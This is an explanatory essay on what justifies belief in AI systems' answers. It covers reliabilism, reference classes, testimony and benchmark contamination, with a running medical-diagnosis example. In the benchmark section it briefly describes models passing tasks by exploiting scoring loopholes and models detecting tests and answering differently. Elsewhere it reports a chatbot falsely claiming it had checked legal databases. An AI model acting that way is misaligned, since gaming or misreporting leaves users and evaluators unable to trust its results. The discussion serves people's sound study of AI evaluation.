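# What justifies trust in an AI system's answers: track record, repeatability, calibrated probability, mechanistic understanding and independent checks

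## What it means to have good reason to believe an AI system's answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them factual questions about medicine, law, science and everyday life, and some of the answers are false. The question of what would make it reasonable to believe an answer belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justification (whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold). It also concerns the researchers who measure how models behave. Why people in fact come to trust machines is a separate question for psychology.

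Suppose a doctor cannot explain the illness of a 34-year-old woman who has weakness in both arms and repeated attacks of severe abdominal pain, but a normal scan. The doctor describes the case to a language model, and its answer is acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited metabolic disorder. The diagnosis is plausible and would account for all the symptoms, but the doctor has never seen a case.

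She could have any of five reasons for believing it. The model may have been right about her earlier patients. It may have given the same answer when she asked again. It may have given porphyria a probability of 90%, which would help her if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 90% probability are right nine times in ten. Researchers may have traced the circuits, or connected parts of the model, that led from the symptoms to the diagnosis. Or she can send a urine sample to a laboratory, where a raised level of porphobilinogen, a substance that builds up during attacks, would support the diagnosis regardless of what the model wrote. She may have one of these reasons without the others. They also bear on different things, since the model's past record concerns other patients and the urine test concerns this one.

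### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. A further step picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, write the text after *t* tokens as *c*ₜ = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ) and the next token as a draw from the distribution *P*(· | *c*ₜ). On this description, a 300-token answer results from 300 draws, each depending on the ones before it.

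Suppose the doctor's reply so far ends with "The most likely diagnosis is acute", and the model gives the next word a probability of 0.6 of being "intermittent" (as in acute intermittent porphyria), 0.3 of being "appendicitis" and 0.1 of being "pancreatitis". (The figures are invented, and each word is treated as a single token.) Developers can sharpen or flatten this distribution by changing the temperature *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change, so three in ten replies with this beginning would continue with "appendicitis". At *T* = 0.5 the three figures become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at *T* = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As *T* approaches zero, the chance that the program picks the most probable token approaches one. The 0.6 is the probability that the next word is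 "intermittent", which is not by definition the probability that this patient has porphyria.

The probabilities come from training. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe the main stage, pre-training, as it applied to the chatbots of 2023. The model receives a stretch of text from the web, predicts the next token, and adjusts its internal weights according to the gap between its prediction and the token that follows. It repeats this over an enormous collection of text. Developers then train the model further. People score its replies, or a program rewards it when, for instance, its solution to a mathematical problem matches the known one, and the weights shift to make replies like those that scored better more probable.

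Pre-training favours the continuations people would probably have written, and a false sentence can be as probable as a true one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, is an expected outcome of this process, not a malfunction. They add that sampling settings such as temperature do not introduce any objective connected with truth. Both points seem right. Their further claim, that nothing inside the process separates true continuations from false ones, is harder to accept as stated, because much of the training text is true and rewarding correct answers makes them more probable wherever someone can check them. Whether a process has truth as its target therefore does not determine whether its statements are mostly true.

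A doctor should not be more confident in a model's diagnosis because it is well written. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If 80% of a model's diagnoses are right, and 99% of both the right and the wrong ones read smoothly, then the share of right diagnoses among the smooth ones is (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99), which is still 80%. A human colleague's fluency would be evidence, because someone who can talk in detail about porphyria has usually studied it.

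Heersmink and colleagues give two examples from 2023. ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815, almost three hundred years after Leonardo's death. Asked for a short essay with references, it cited an article that did not exist, complete with journal, volume and page numbers. The models are old, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of present models. But the examples still show how little the form of an answer reveals about its accuracy, since nothing in either text would have warned a reader who did not already know the subject.

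### Truth, justified belief and knowledge

A person can believe a true answer without knowing that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, in which a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Likewise, a doctor who settled on porphyria by opening a textbook at random would not know that the patient had it, even if the diagnosis was correct.

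Most epistemologists now think these three conditions are not enough for knowledge. Suppose a clock that has always kept good time stopped exactly twelve hours ago. A passer-by who glances at it forms a belief about the time that is reasonable, given the clock's history, but true only by luck. Edmund Gettier made cases of this type famous in 1963, although the Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described one around the year 770, in which a traveller sees a mirage and then happens to find water under a rock at the same spot. Similarly, the hospital's software might freeze and keep displaying the answer for the previous patient, who by coincidence also had porphyria. The doctor would have good grounds for her true belief, but she would not know that her patient has porphyria.

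A person's surroundings can also make a true belief a matter of luck. In an example Alvin Goldman published in 1976, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. His eyesight is normal, yet most philosophers hesitate to say he knows it is a barn. A doctor who asks a model for references may be in the same position. If four of the five are made up and she happens to pick the real one, her belief that it is real is true but could easily have been false.

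Philosophers have proposed many extra conditions to exclude such cases, but none is generally accepted. Justification is the more useful notion for the doctor, because she can look for reasons to believe an answer but cannot check whether she is right only by luck. A justified belief can still be false, so a single wrong answer does not show that it was unreasonable to rely on the system.

It also matters which reason a belief rests on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is dangerous when a black cat crosses the street. She has good reason for her belief but doesn't hold it for that reason, so epistemologists say she has propositional but not doxastic justification. Likewise, a doctor may have a positive urine test on file and still believe a patient has porphyria because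 the model's reply sounded confident.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the philosophical literature and describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different writers identify with goodwill, commitment or responsibility. For example, a patient who trusts her doctor may feel betrayed by a careless misdiagnosis and may fairly demand an explanation or an apology, but nobody can reasonably demand an apology from a lamp that fails to light. People rely on lamps and cars, and trust them only in a figurative sense.

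Trust is an attitude towards a person or thing, trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification before a court convicted her of fraud. Her patients very probably trusted her, because they didn't know she was unqualified.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system in the full sense, but the doctor doesn't have to settle that to decide whether to act on the diagnosis. Her decision is about reliance, which here means acting on or believing a system's answer, whether or not there is good reason to. The question is when there is good reason to rely on an answer.

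### Opacity

Relying on a lamp seldom raises philosophical difficulties, partly because an electrician can take it apart and explain how it works. No one can do this with a large computation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the standard definition of this condition, called epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time *t* if X does not know, at *t*, every element of the process that bears on whether its result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

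Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, restate the definition in terms of two abilities. The first is to access the steps that justify the result, and the second is to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time that suits a human being. Someone who understands a processor's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but no one could do this for the reply about porphyria. When a company publishes its model's weights, users have the first ability without the second, because they can look up any of the numbers but can't survey the computation. When the company keeps the weights on its own servers, users have neither.

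Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys left it unclear which elements of a simulation count as relevant. If they are a few large steps, a scientist may well know them all, and the simulation is no longer opaque, but if they are single additions, it is doubtful that every one matters. Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek avoid this problem, but he finds their account of opacity too narrow because it covers only whether the computation is correct. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

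The amendment matters even more for language models than for simulations. A climate simulation solves equations that scientists wrote down, so checking every step would at least show that the program had solved them. If the doctor checked every multiplication behind the answer she received, she would learn only that the computer had multiplied correctly, and she still wouldn't know why those multiplications produced the answer "porphyria".

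Opacity counts against an AI system's answer less than one might expect, given that people are opaque too. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that opacity in Humphreys's sense is common in minds and societies. We can observe what goes into and comes out of many processes in our own brains, but not the processes themselves. The doctor cannot see how a radiologist reaches a conclusion either, and she reasonably acts on the radiologist's report. Opacity takes away the reasons for belief that come from following the steps. Whether other kinds of reasons can make up for that loss depends on what justification requires.

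### Internalism and externalism

Internalists hold that justification depends entirely on what is internal to the believer, which most of them take to be the reasons she can find by reflection. Externalists deny this. According to process reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs, even if the believer is unaware of this.

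The standard case against externalism is Laurence BonJour's from 1980, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* discusses at length. BonJour imagines Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour concludes that Norman's belief is not justified. A doctor who installs a program she has never heard of and believes its first answer resembles Norman, even if the program is right 99 times in 100.

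Some externalists reply with cases in which a belief seems justified even though the believer can't give reasons for it. Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist but cannot name anything he did. He is racist, and she has unconsciously registered subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is justified and that Nour knows her host is racist. Other externalists accept BonJour's verdict on Norman and hold that justification requires something of the believer in addition to a reliable process.

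A second internalist argument, the new evil demon problem, compares an ordinary person with a duplicate who has the same experiences but whom a demon systematically deceives. The two seem equally justified, although only the ordinary person forms beliefs reliably. In an AI version of the case, two doctors in different hospitals use the same model and have seen the same good results. A faulty update then reaches one hospital, with no visible change on the screens. Internalists would say that both doctors are still equally justified in believing what they read. A strict reliabilist would say that only the doctor with the working model is justified, and might add that the other has an excuse but not a justification.

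This dispute remains open, but it matters less in practice than it might seem. A doctor deciding what to believe can use only the reasons she has, so unknown facts about the model's reliability cannot guide her, whereas a hospital deciding whether to buy the model wants those facts and can pay someone to find them. Internalism also does not require the doctor to see the model's inner steps. Even if the model is opaque, she can have other reasons to believe its answer, such as its results on five hundred earlier cases or a laboratory report. Durán and Formanek respond to opacity with an externalist view, computational reliabilism, which bases justified belief in a computer's results on the reliability of the process that produced them.

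### The model, the user and the run of cases

Discussions of AI and knowledge often confuse three questions: whether the model knows the answer, whether the user who believes it knows, and whether the system deserves reliance across many cases. Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer no to the first. They argue that language models form no beliefs, and if knowledge requires belief, the models know nothing. Even if they are right, the doctor who believes a model's answer could still know it, just as a nurse can know that a patient has a fever by reading a thermometer, which has no beliefs.

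Whether the user knows the answer is correct is also separate from how good the system is in general. With a clear laboratory result, the doctor may know that her patient has porphyria even if the model that suggested it is wrong half the time. Conversely, a model that is right in 95 of every 100 comparable cases may well be worth using in the hospital but still be wrong about this patient.

The discussion below is mainly about the user's belief and about reliance across many cases. It considers whether the model itself knows only where an argument depends on it. A success rate over many patients is not enough by itself to determine what to believe about one of them, and the first difficulty is deciding which patients to count.

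## Past success as a ground for trust

A doctor who relies on a model because it was right about her earlier patients is reasoning as people do about weather forecasts, thermometers and colleagues. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, explains why such reasoning might work. Goldman observed that the ways of forming beliefs that seem to justify them, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false ones. He therefore judged whether a belief is justified by the proportion of true beliefs that the process behind it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that the required proportion is vague, though it must be well above one half and need not be 100%.

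Goldman added that a belief inferred from other beliefs is justified only if those beliefs are justified too. The doctor infers that her patient has porphyria from two beliefs: that the model gave this diagnosis, and that its diagnoses are usually right. She can justify the first by reading the screen, but for the second she needs a record of the model's past answers or some other evidence that it is usually right.

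Someone has to check that record without using the model. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has no evidence that it works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, counts this as another correct reading, and eventually decides that the gauge is reliable. Her method could never reveal a faulty gauge, so it gives her no reason to trust hers. A hospital would make the same mistake if it used a model to check that model's own past diagnoses.

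Reliability can mean either a frequency or a propensity. The frequency is the share of a process's answers that have been true, and the propensity is the share that would be true over a suitable range of cases, including cases that never arise. The two can differ a good deal when the record is short. For example, a model with a propensity of 80% has about an 11% chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly, which would give it a frequency of 100%. The doctor needs to know the propensity because her patient is a new case, and she can use the frequency as evidence of it.

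### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies reliabilism to algorithms, especially those that learn from data. He defines a person as justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time. To achieve this, its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using "reliability indicators", which are methods, measurements, skills and practices that count in favour of an algorithm's reliability. People can use these indicators without following the computation, so the theory suits opaque systems.

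Durán favours propensity over frequency, though he says the choice makes no difference to his argument. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), however, describes the theory as frequentist, and Durán and Formanek allowed either sense in 2018.

Durán and Formanek also ask more of the believer than Goldman did. They require a researcher who relies on a method of checking a simulation to have reasons to think the method is reliable. Their version suits the doctor better, since she can use only the reasons she has. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes what she gains as defeasible reasons, meaning reasons that further evidence can outweigh. However good the model's record is, a normal porphobilinogen level during an attack would count heavily against its diagnosis.

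Durán sorts the indicators into three types. One type, technical performance, includes test results and how developers collected data, handled errors and tried the algorithm on unfamiliar material. For the doctor's model, the most useful indicator of this type would be how its past diagnoses compare with those laboratories later confirmed.

A second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns the expert knowledge and theory that go into an algorithm. BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, uses a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a twin system that finds a drug by data analysis alone, and he considers its output less well justified. A language model seems closer to the twin because, although doctors may have scored some of its replies during training, nobody wrote the biochemistry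 of porphyria into it. Durán allows that such a system's output can still become justified once experts have assessed it against what they already know.

He calls the remaining type the social construction of reliability, meaning debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the communities concerned. After the announcement about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and the team behind it largely agreed. For a language model, the equivalents would be published reports of its mistakes, and trials that other hospitals have repeated. Acceptance is evidence of reliability only if the people who accept a system can notice when it is wrong, so satisfied users who never check its answers add no evidence, however many there are. Durán admits that he gives no general rule for weighing conflicting indicators.

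### A network that sorted faces

Durán tests his theory on a neural network built by Wu and Zhang (2016), who defend it in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, 730 of them convicted or wanted criminals, and trained the network to label each face "criminal" or "non-criminal". It correctly labelled 89.51% of the photographs held back from training. Its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.954. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen criminal's photograph a higher criminality score than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. Durán mistakenly treats the 0.954 as an accuracy of about 95%, but his argument doesn't depend on this mistake.

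Wu and Zhang repeated the experiment with random labels on the same photographs to rule out overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training examples. Average accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of chance. They concluded that only a real difference between the two groups of faces could explain the original result.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the network could have learned only to recognise where each photograph came from. In that case, random labels would also have removed the connection between source and label, so accuracy would still have fallen to about 50%. The test is evidence against overfitting, but it can't distinguish a network that detects criminals from one that detects police photographs.

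The criminals' photographs came from the police, and the others came from the internet. Wu and Zhang took precautions, such as cropping the pictures to the face and adding visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras. With the strongest noise, accuracy fell to 76.88%. They could not control for the men's social and economic status, and they expected that the network would have done worse if they had.

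Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how well a program can do by exploiting such differences. They trained a simple classifier to separate police mugshots from faces in an unrelated collection of photographs, and it correctly classified 95.86% of new pictures from the same two sources. When they tried it on 689 photographs from a third source, whose subjects had almost certainly never been convicted of a crime, it labelled 63% of them criminal.

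Durán rejects the network's outputs mainly on other grounds, arguing that predictive accuracy is not enough for scientific value. Ptolemy's model predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about how they move. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network does not draw on what criminologists, psychologists and lawyers know about these. He thinks the network performs well technically but lacks the other kinds of indicator.

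His definition probably does not support this verdict. He defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time, and the network labelled nine photographs in ten correctly. If its outputs must also fit established criminology before anyone may believe them, then justification depends on something besides a tendency towards truth. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, warn against this move. They imagine a theory that recognises only two processes, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". It would give sensible verdicts, but it would be reliabilist in name only, because the judgement about evidence would determine every verdict.

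Durán could offer a better defence by treating what people know about crime as evidence about the network's propensity to answer correctly. There is no known way in which a conviction could show in a man's face, so a network that appears to detect convictions is probably detecting something else, and it will probably fail where that other thing is absent. This argument is reliabilist and gives the right verdict, but it relies on the propensity sense of reliability, which Durán said made no difference because the frequency of success was high. It also requires background knowledge that the test scores did not provide.

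Using background knowledge in this way is legitimate, but it has a consequence that Durán may not welcome. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a more convincing experiment would use pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. They don't expect any network to be able to tell which twin that is. If one did so repeatedly, on new twins, a reliabilist would have to take its outputs seriously even if no criminologist could explain them.

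### Which cases to count

Wu and Zhang pointed out that their success rate would not carry over to men in general. Their network flagged about 89% of the criminals and 7% of the others. They put the crime rate in China at 0.36%, so 100,000 men would include 360 criminals. The network would flag about 320 of them, along with about 6,975 innocent men, so only 4.39% of the men it flagged would be criminals. In their own sample, where 39% of the men were criminals, the same rates make about 89% of the flagged men criminals. The two results differ only because the reference class, the set of cases over which one counts successes, has changed.

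Conee and Feldman treat the generality problem as the main objection to reliabilism. The problem is which description of how a belief was formed determines its reliability. In their example, Smith looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. She has used her eyesight, identified a tree by its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. People are usually right when they do either of the first two and seldom right when they do the third. The same objection applies to the doctor's question about porphyria.

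1. A success rate belongs to a reference class, never to a single answer.
2. The doctor's question belongs to many classes at once, including medical questions, difficult diagnoses, and cases of abdominal pain with weakness and a normal scan. The model's success rate may differ from one to the next.
3. A success rate justifies a particular degree of confidence in this answer only if the doctor has reason to think she has chosen the right class.
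4. When a question is unusual, there are few past cases like it, and nobody knows which of its unusual features affect the model's accuracy.
5. So in unusual cases, where the doctor most needs help, past success does not justify any particular degree of confidence.

Suppose the hospital has checked 1,000 of the model's diagnoses and found that 950 were right, a success rate of 95%. Forty of those patients had abdominal pain, weak limbs and a normal scan, like the current patient, and the model was right about only 24 of them, or 60%. If the doctor goes by the overall rate, she will expect one error in twenty, although the model has been wrong about two in five patients like hers. Even if it had been wrong about all forty, the overall rate would have fallen only to 92.6%, because the model was right about 926 of the other 960 patients.

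The narrower the class she uses, the fewer past cases she has to judge the model by. Suppose ten of the forty were women under 40, and the model was right about nine of them. Her estimate of its accuracy for that group would be 90%, but with ten cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If she kept dividing the ten by medication or family history, she could end up with no past patients to count.

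She must also define the class by things she can observe. The model's success rate among patients with porphyria would not help her, since she doesn't know whether this patient has it.

### Replies to the objection

Some reliabilists try to find one correct class for every belief. James Beebe proposes the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no relevant way of dividing it would change the success rate. This excludes the class of all 1,000 patients, because the success rate is 95% for the whole class but 60% for the forty. But the doctor can't tell whether the forty are homogeneous unless she knows everything that affects the model's accuracy. Dutant and Olsson object that Beebe's rule either fails to select a single class or makes reliability the same thing as truth. The second might happen if the divisions continue until each class holds one case, since its success rate is then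 either 0% or 100%.

Jack Lyons identifies a process by the procedure the mind follows and the conditions that affect how well it works, as lighting affects eyesight. This is less helpful for a language model, which runs the same program for every question, so only the conditions could distinguish one process from another. But Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, observes that scientists do not yet understand the conditions under which such systems do well on new data.

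Another approach starts from how people ordinarily describe things. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people naming an object almost always chose the same moderately general word, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Erik Olsson suggests that people would also agree on how to describe the way someone formed a belief. Most would say, for example, that Smith saw the tree. Conee and Feldman had already argued that everyday descriptions are too broad, because a quick glance is enough to learn that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Similarly, most people would probably say that the doctor "asked a chatbot", a description that covers easy questions about spelling as well as questions about rare diseases.

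Goldman argues that a person can recognise reliability without settling how to describe the process. Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, and her friend Henry can see that her technique is reliable even though he couldn't describe it in detail. That seems right, and a doctor can know that a model is good at diagnosis in the same way. But if Henry has only seen Geraldine shoot from close to the basket, he doesn't know how she would do from the halfway line.

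Other philosophers reply that every theory of justification faces some version of the problem, but even if they are right, that doesn't help the doctor. She can ask for records sorted by the features that specialists expect to matter, with enough cases in each group, and be less confident when a patient resembles none of the cases. The objection is much weaker against the hospital if it is deciding whether to use the model for all its patients. Those patients are the right reference class, and the hospital can rely on the 95% figure as long as next year's patients resemble last year's.

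### Test scores as a record

Most users don't have records like a hospital's. The evidence of past success they can look up is usually benchmark scores, which are success rates on fixed sets of questions with known answers. How well a score predicts success on other questions depends on how similar they are to the benchmark's.

Duede argues that good test results are never enough to justify belief in a model's reliability. Training can produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data but may behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual events are common when taken together, and a test can include only a few of them. Because the models are opaque, scientists also cannot inspect them to find out where they will fail. Duede still thinks belief in a model's reliability can be justified, but he concludes that the justification is of a new kind, different from the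 grounds for relying on scientific instruments or human experts.

His argument is strongest when the test questions come from the same source as the training data, as they did with the faces. A trial on the hospital's own patients would avoid much of this problem, but rare mistakes would still be hard to rule out. A model that makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 167 has about a 5% chance of making none in 500 cases.

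A record from one place or time may also fail to hold in another. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched what local clinicians judged best. This shows that a hospital should not assume a foreign record applies to its own patients, though disagreement with local clinicians doesn't prove the system wrong. Reliability also changes over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so their record from that time understates how reliable they are now. A company can replace a language model overnight, and the old model's record is then weak evidence about the new one unless someone has compared them.

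Benchmark scores can mislead even about the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Language models learn from text on the web, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 problems have leaked into a model's training data, and the model gets all of these right but only 60% of the others. It will score 68%, eight points above its accuracy on problems that are new to it. Faulty answer keys can lower a score by marking correct answers wrong.

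SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, had both faults. OpenAI audited it and reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Because of how these problems were selected, that figure does not apply to the whole set. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The two faults together are worse than either alone, since a model may pass a faulty test only because it remembers the solution the test expects.

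Scores also depend on what the testers count as success. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 programming tasks, but 20 of those passes come from exploiting a loophole in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Its success rate is 80% if the testers accept those 20, 60% if they count them as failures, and 75% if they leave them out. A user who sees only one of these rates needs to know which rule produced it. METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task an AI system can complete, faced this choice in June 2026. It gave three different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the scoring, and did not regard them as robust.

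A track record can also mislead if a model can recognise that it is being tested and answers differently when it does. Every case in the record would then come from a test, unlike the case of the doctor's patient, and the model's accuracy could differ between the two. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too. Testers can reduce the problem by scoring a sample of the answers the model gives in ordinary use, if they have another way to find out which are right.

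## Whether an AI system can be believed as a human source is believed

Patients seldom see a record of their doctor's past diagnoses, yet they reasonably believe what she tells them. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people in this way. Philosophers call what people tell us testimony, a term that covers casual remarks and textbooks as well as statements in court. If a language model's answers were a kind of testimony, a user might reasonably believe them without first collecting evidence about the model.

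### Depending on other people

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes the theory of relativity, though he doubts he could ever follow the mathematics behind it. He argues that such beliefs are rational if he has good reasons to think someone else has good reasons for them. If they weren't rational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society discovered more, because each person could check a smaller share of the discoveries.

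Scientists depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then examined more than two million photographs to find and measure 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson should usually defer to experts rather than make up her own mind. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than they would to an expert, who could test the arguments directly.

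He also requires every chain of deference to end with someone who has the evidence. If a nurse believes a doctor who believes a radiologist, the radiologist must have looked at the scan. It is hard to see who has the evidence when a language model suggests porphyria. The doctor has examined the patient, and the people who wrote the medical articles in the training data knew the disease, but no person has connected this patient's findings with the disease.

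### Belief by default or on evidence

Philosophers disagree about what justifies belief in testimony. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that a hearer has some reason to believe what anyone tells her, even if she knows nothing about the speaker's honesty or ability, though stronger reasons can outweigh that reason. Reductionists hold that she needs independent evidence that the speaker, or people in general, are reliable. Critics object that nobody has personally checked enough statements to have such evidence.

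Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that even young children may have evidence that speakers are generally reliable. A child hears people talk about the cat and sees that they are looking at it, so she learns early that people usually talk about what they know. Goldman does not try to settle whether a hearer needs such evidence before believing a speaker, because what she learns about the speaker matters either way. For example, someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed has some reason to believe a man she hears describing the passing traffic, but she loses that reason if she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold.

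For chatbots, the two accounts have much the same practical result. A reductionist would tell the doctor to find evidence that the model is reliable, such as a track record. Burge and Foley might let her believe it by default, if its output counts as telling her something. But she knows that models can state falsehoods as fluently as truths, and knowing this undercuts that default somewhat as seeing the blindfold does. If the blindfolded man had been right about the last fifty cars, she could believe him again, but his record would now be her reason. Ordinary human fallibility doesn't cancel the default, so the comparison holds only if the model's errors on questions like hers are common enough or hard enough to notice.

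### Choosing between experts

Goldman's main question is how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and licences
- the experts' interests and biases
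- their track records.

A novice often can't judge the arguments directly, because many of the premises belong to the experts' own field. Goldman thinks she can sometimes judge them indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, this is some sign that the first knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are.

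Agreement can mislead as well. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, right or wrong, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument, that non-independent opinions add no evidence, is not true in general. A simple case supports him. Suppose a doctor's diagnoses are right 80% of the time, and a junior colleague who reviews them endorses all the right ones and half the wrong ones. Her opinion depends on his, but her endorsement still raises the probability that a diagnosis is right to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

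### Magnus's five methods

People who read a claim on an unfamiliar website often know even less about its source than Goldman's novice does. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus examines five methods they use to decide whether to believe the claim, and argues that chatbots undermine all of them to some degree. His examples come from ChatGPT in 2023.

People believe established sources on their authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be such a source, because it has a model of how people write but no independent connection to the world they write about. He imagines a model trained on everything people have written about chess. It might play fairly well, but sometimes it would make an illegal move or respond with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. He considers a counterexample by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model only on records of games of Othello and found evidence that it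 represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot also learns from a great deal of other text, including discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello*, which can lead it astray.

This shows that chatbots can go wrong, but it doesn't rule out their being authorities. People believe a thermometer, which has no concern for the truth either, because they have evidence that it is accurate. Whether a chatbot represents medicine well enough to be believed in the same way is an empirical question.

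**Plausibility of style.** Magnus rejects this method too, since a model's fluency, unlike a person's, is no sign of knowledge.

Magnus thinks that judging a chatbot's claim by its plausibility can justify rejecting the claim but not accepting it. When he asked about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", ChatGPT replied that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone could see from the name that this was wrong. A plausible claim is sometimes worth believing when a person sincerely asserts it, but Magnus argues that a chatbot does not distinguish assertion from conjecture. Current models often write that they are unsure, but this helps only if they are wrong more often when they say so.

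**Checking against what one knows.** A reader can test a source on familiar matters and, if it does well, believe it on unfamiliar ones. Magnus calls this "calibration", in a sense unrelated to probabilities. It works for ordinary sources because their reliability is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's knowledge does. ChatGPT, however, gave a good account of inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, but a bad one of the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. A language model's limits may be related to the reader's. The diseases a doctor knows best tend to be common ones, which also fill more of the training text, so a model could pass all her checks and still be unreliable on a rare disease such as porphyria.

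Sampling means consulting several sources and believing only what more than one of them supports. Magnus thinks that asking a chatbot again, or asking another chatbot, adds little. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had made up were real. It replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not consult, and a judge later fined him and a colleague for citing them. Magnus then asks why anyone who will consult traditional sources should use a chatbot too. One good reason is that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. For example, a doctor may not have thought of porphyria, but once a model suggests it, she can order the right test.

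Magnus concludes that anyone who trusts a chatbot needs a reason they can explain clearly, and that the familiar methods don't provide one. He doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never be trusted.

### Someone to answer for the claim

Even an accurate chatbot may lack qualities that let people trust human sources. Many philosophers of science hold that scientists must trust one another, not merely rely on one another. A physicist on a team of 99 can't check all her colleagues' work, so she depends on their honesty, care, and judgement about which risks of error are acceptable. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls this position the necessary trust view and argues that opaque AI systems do not fit it.

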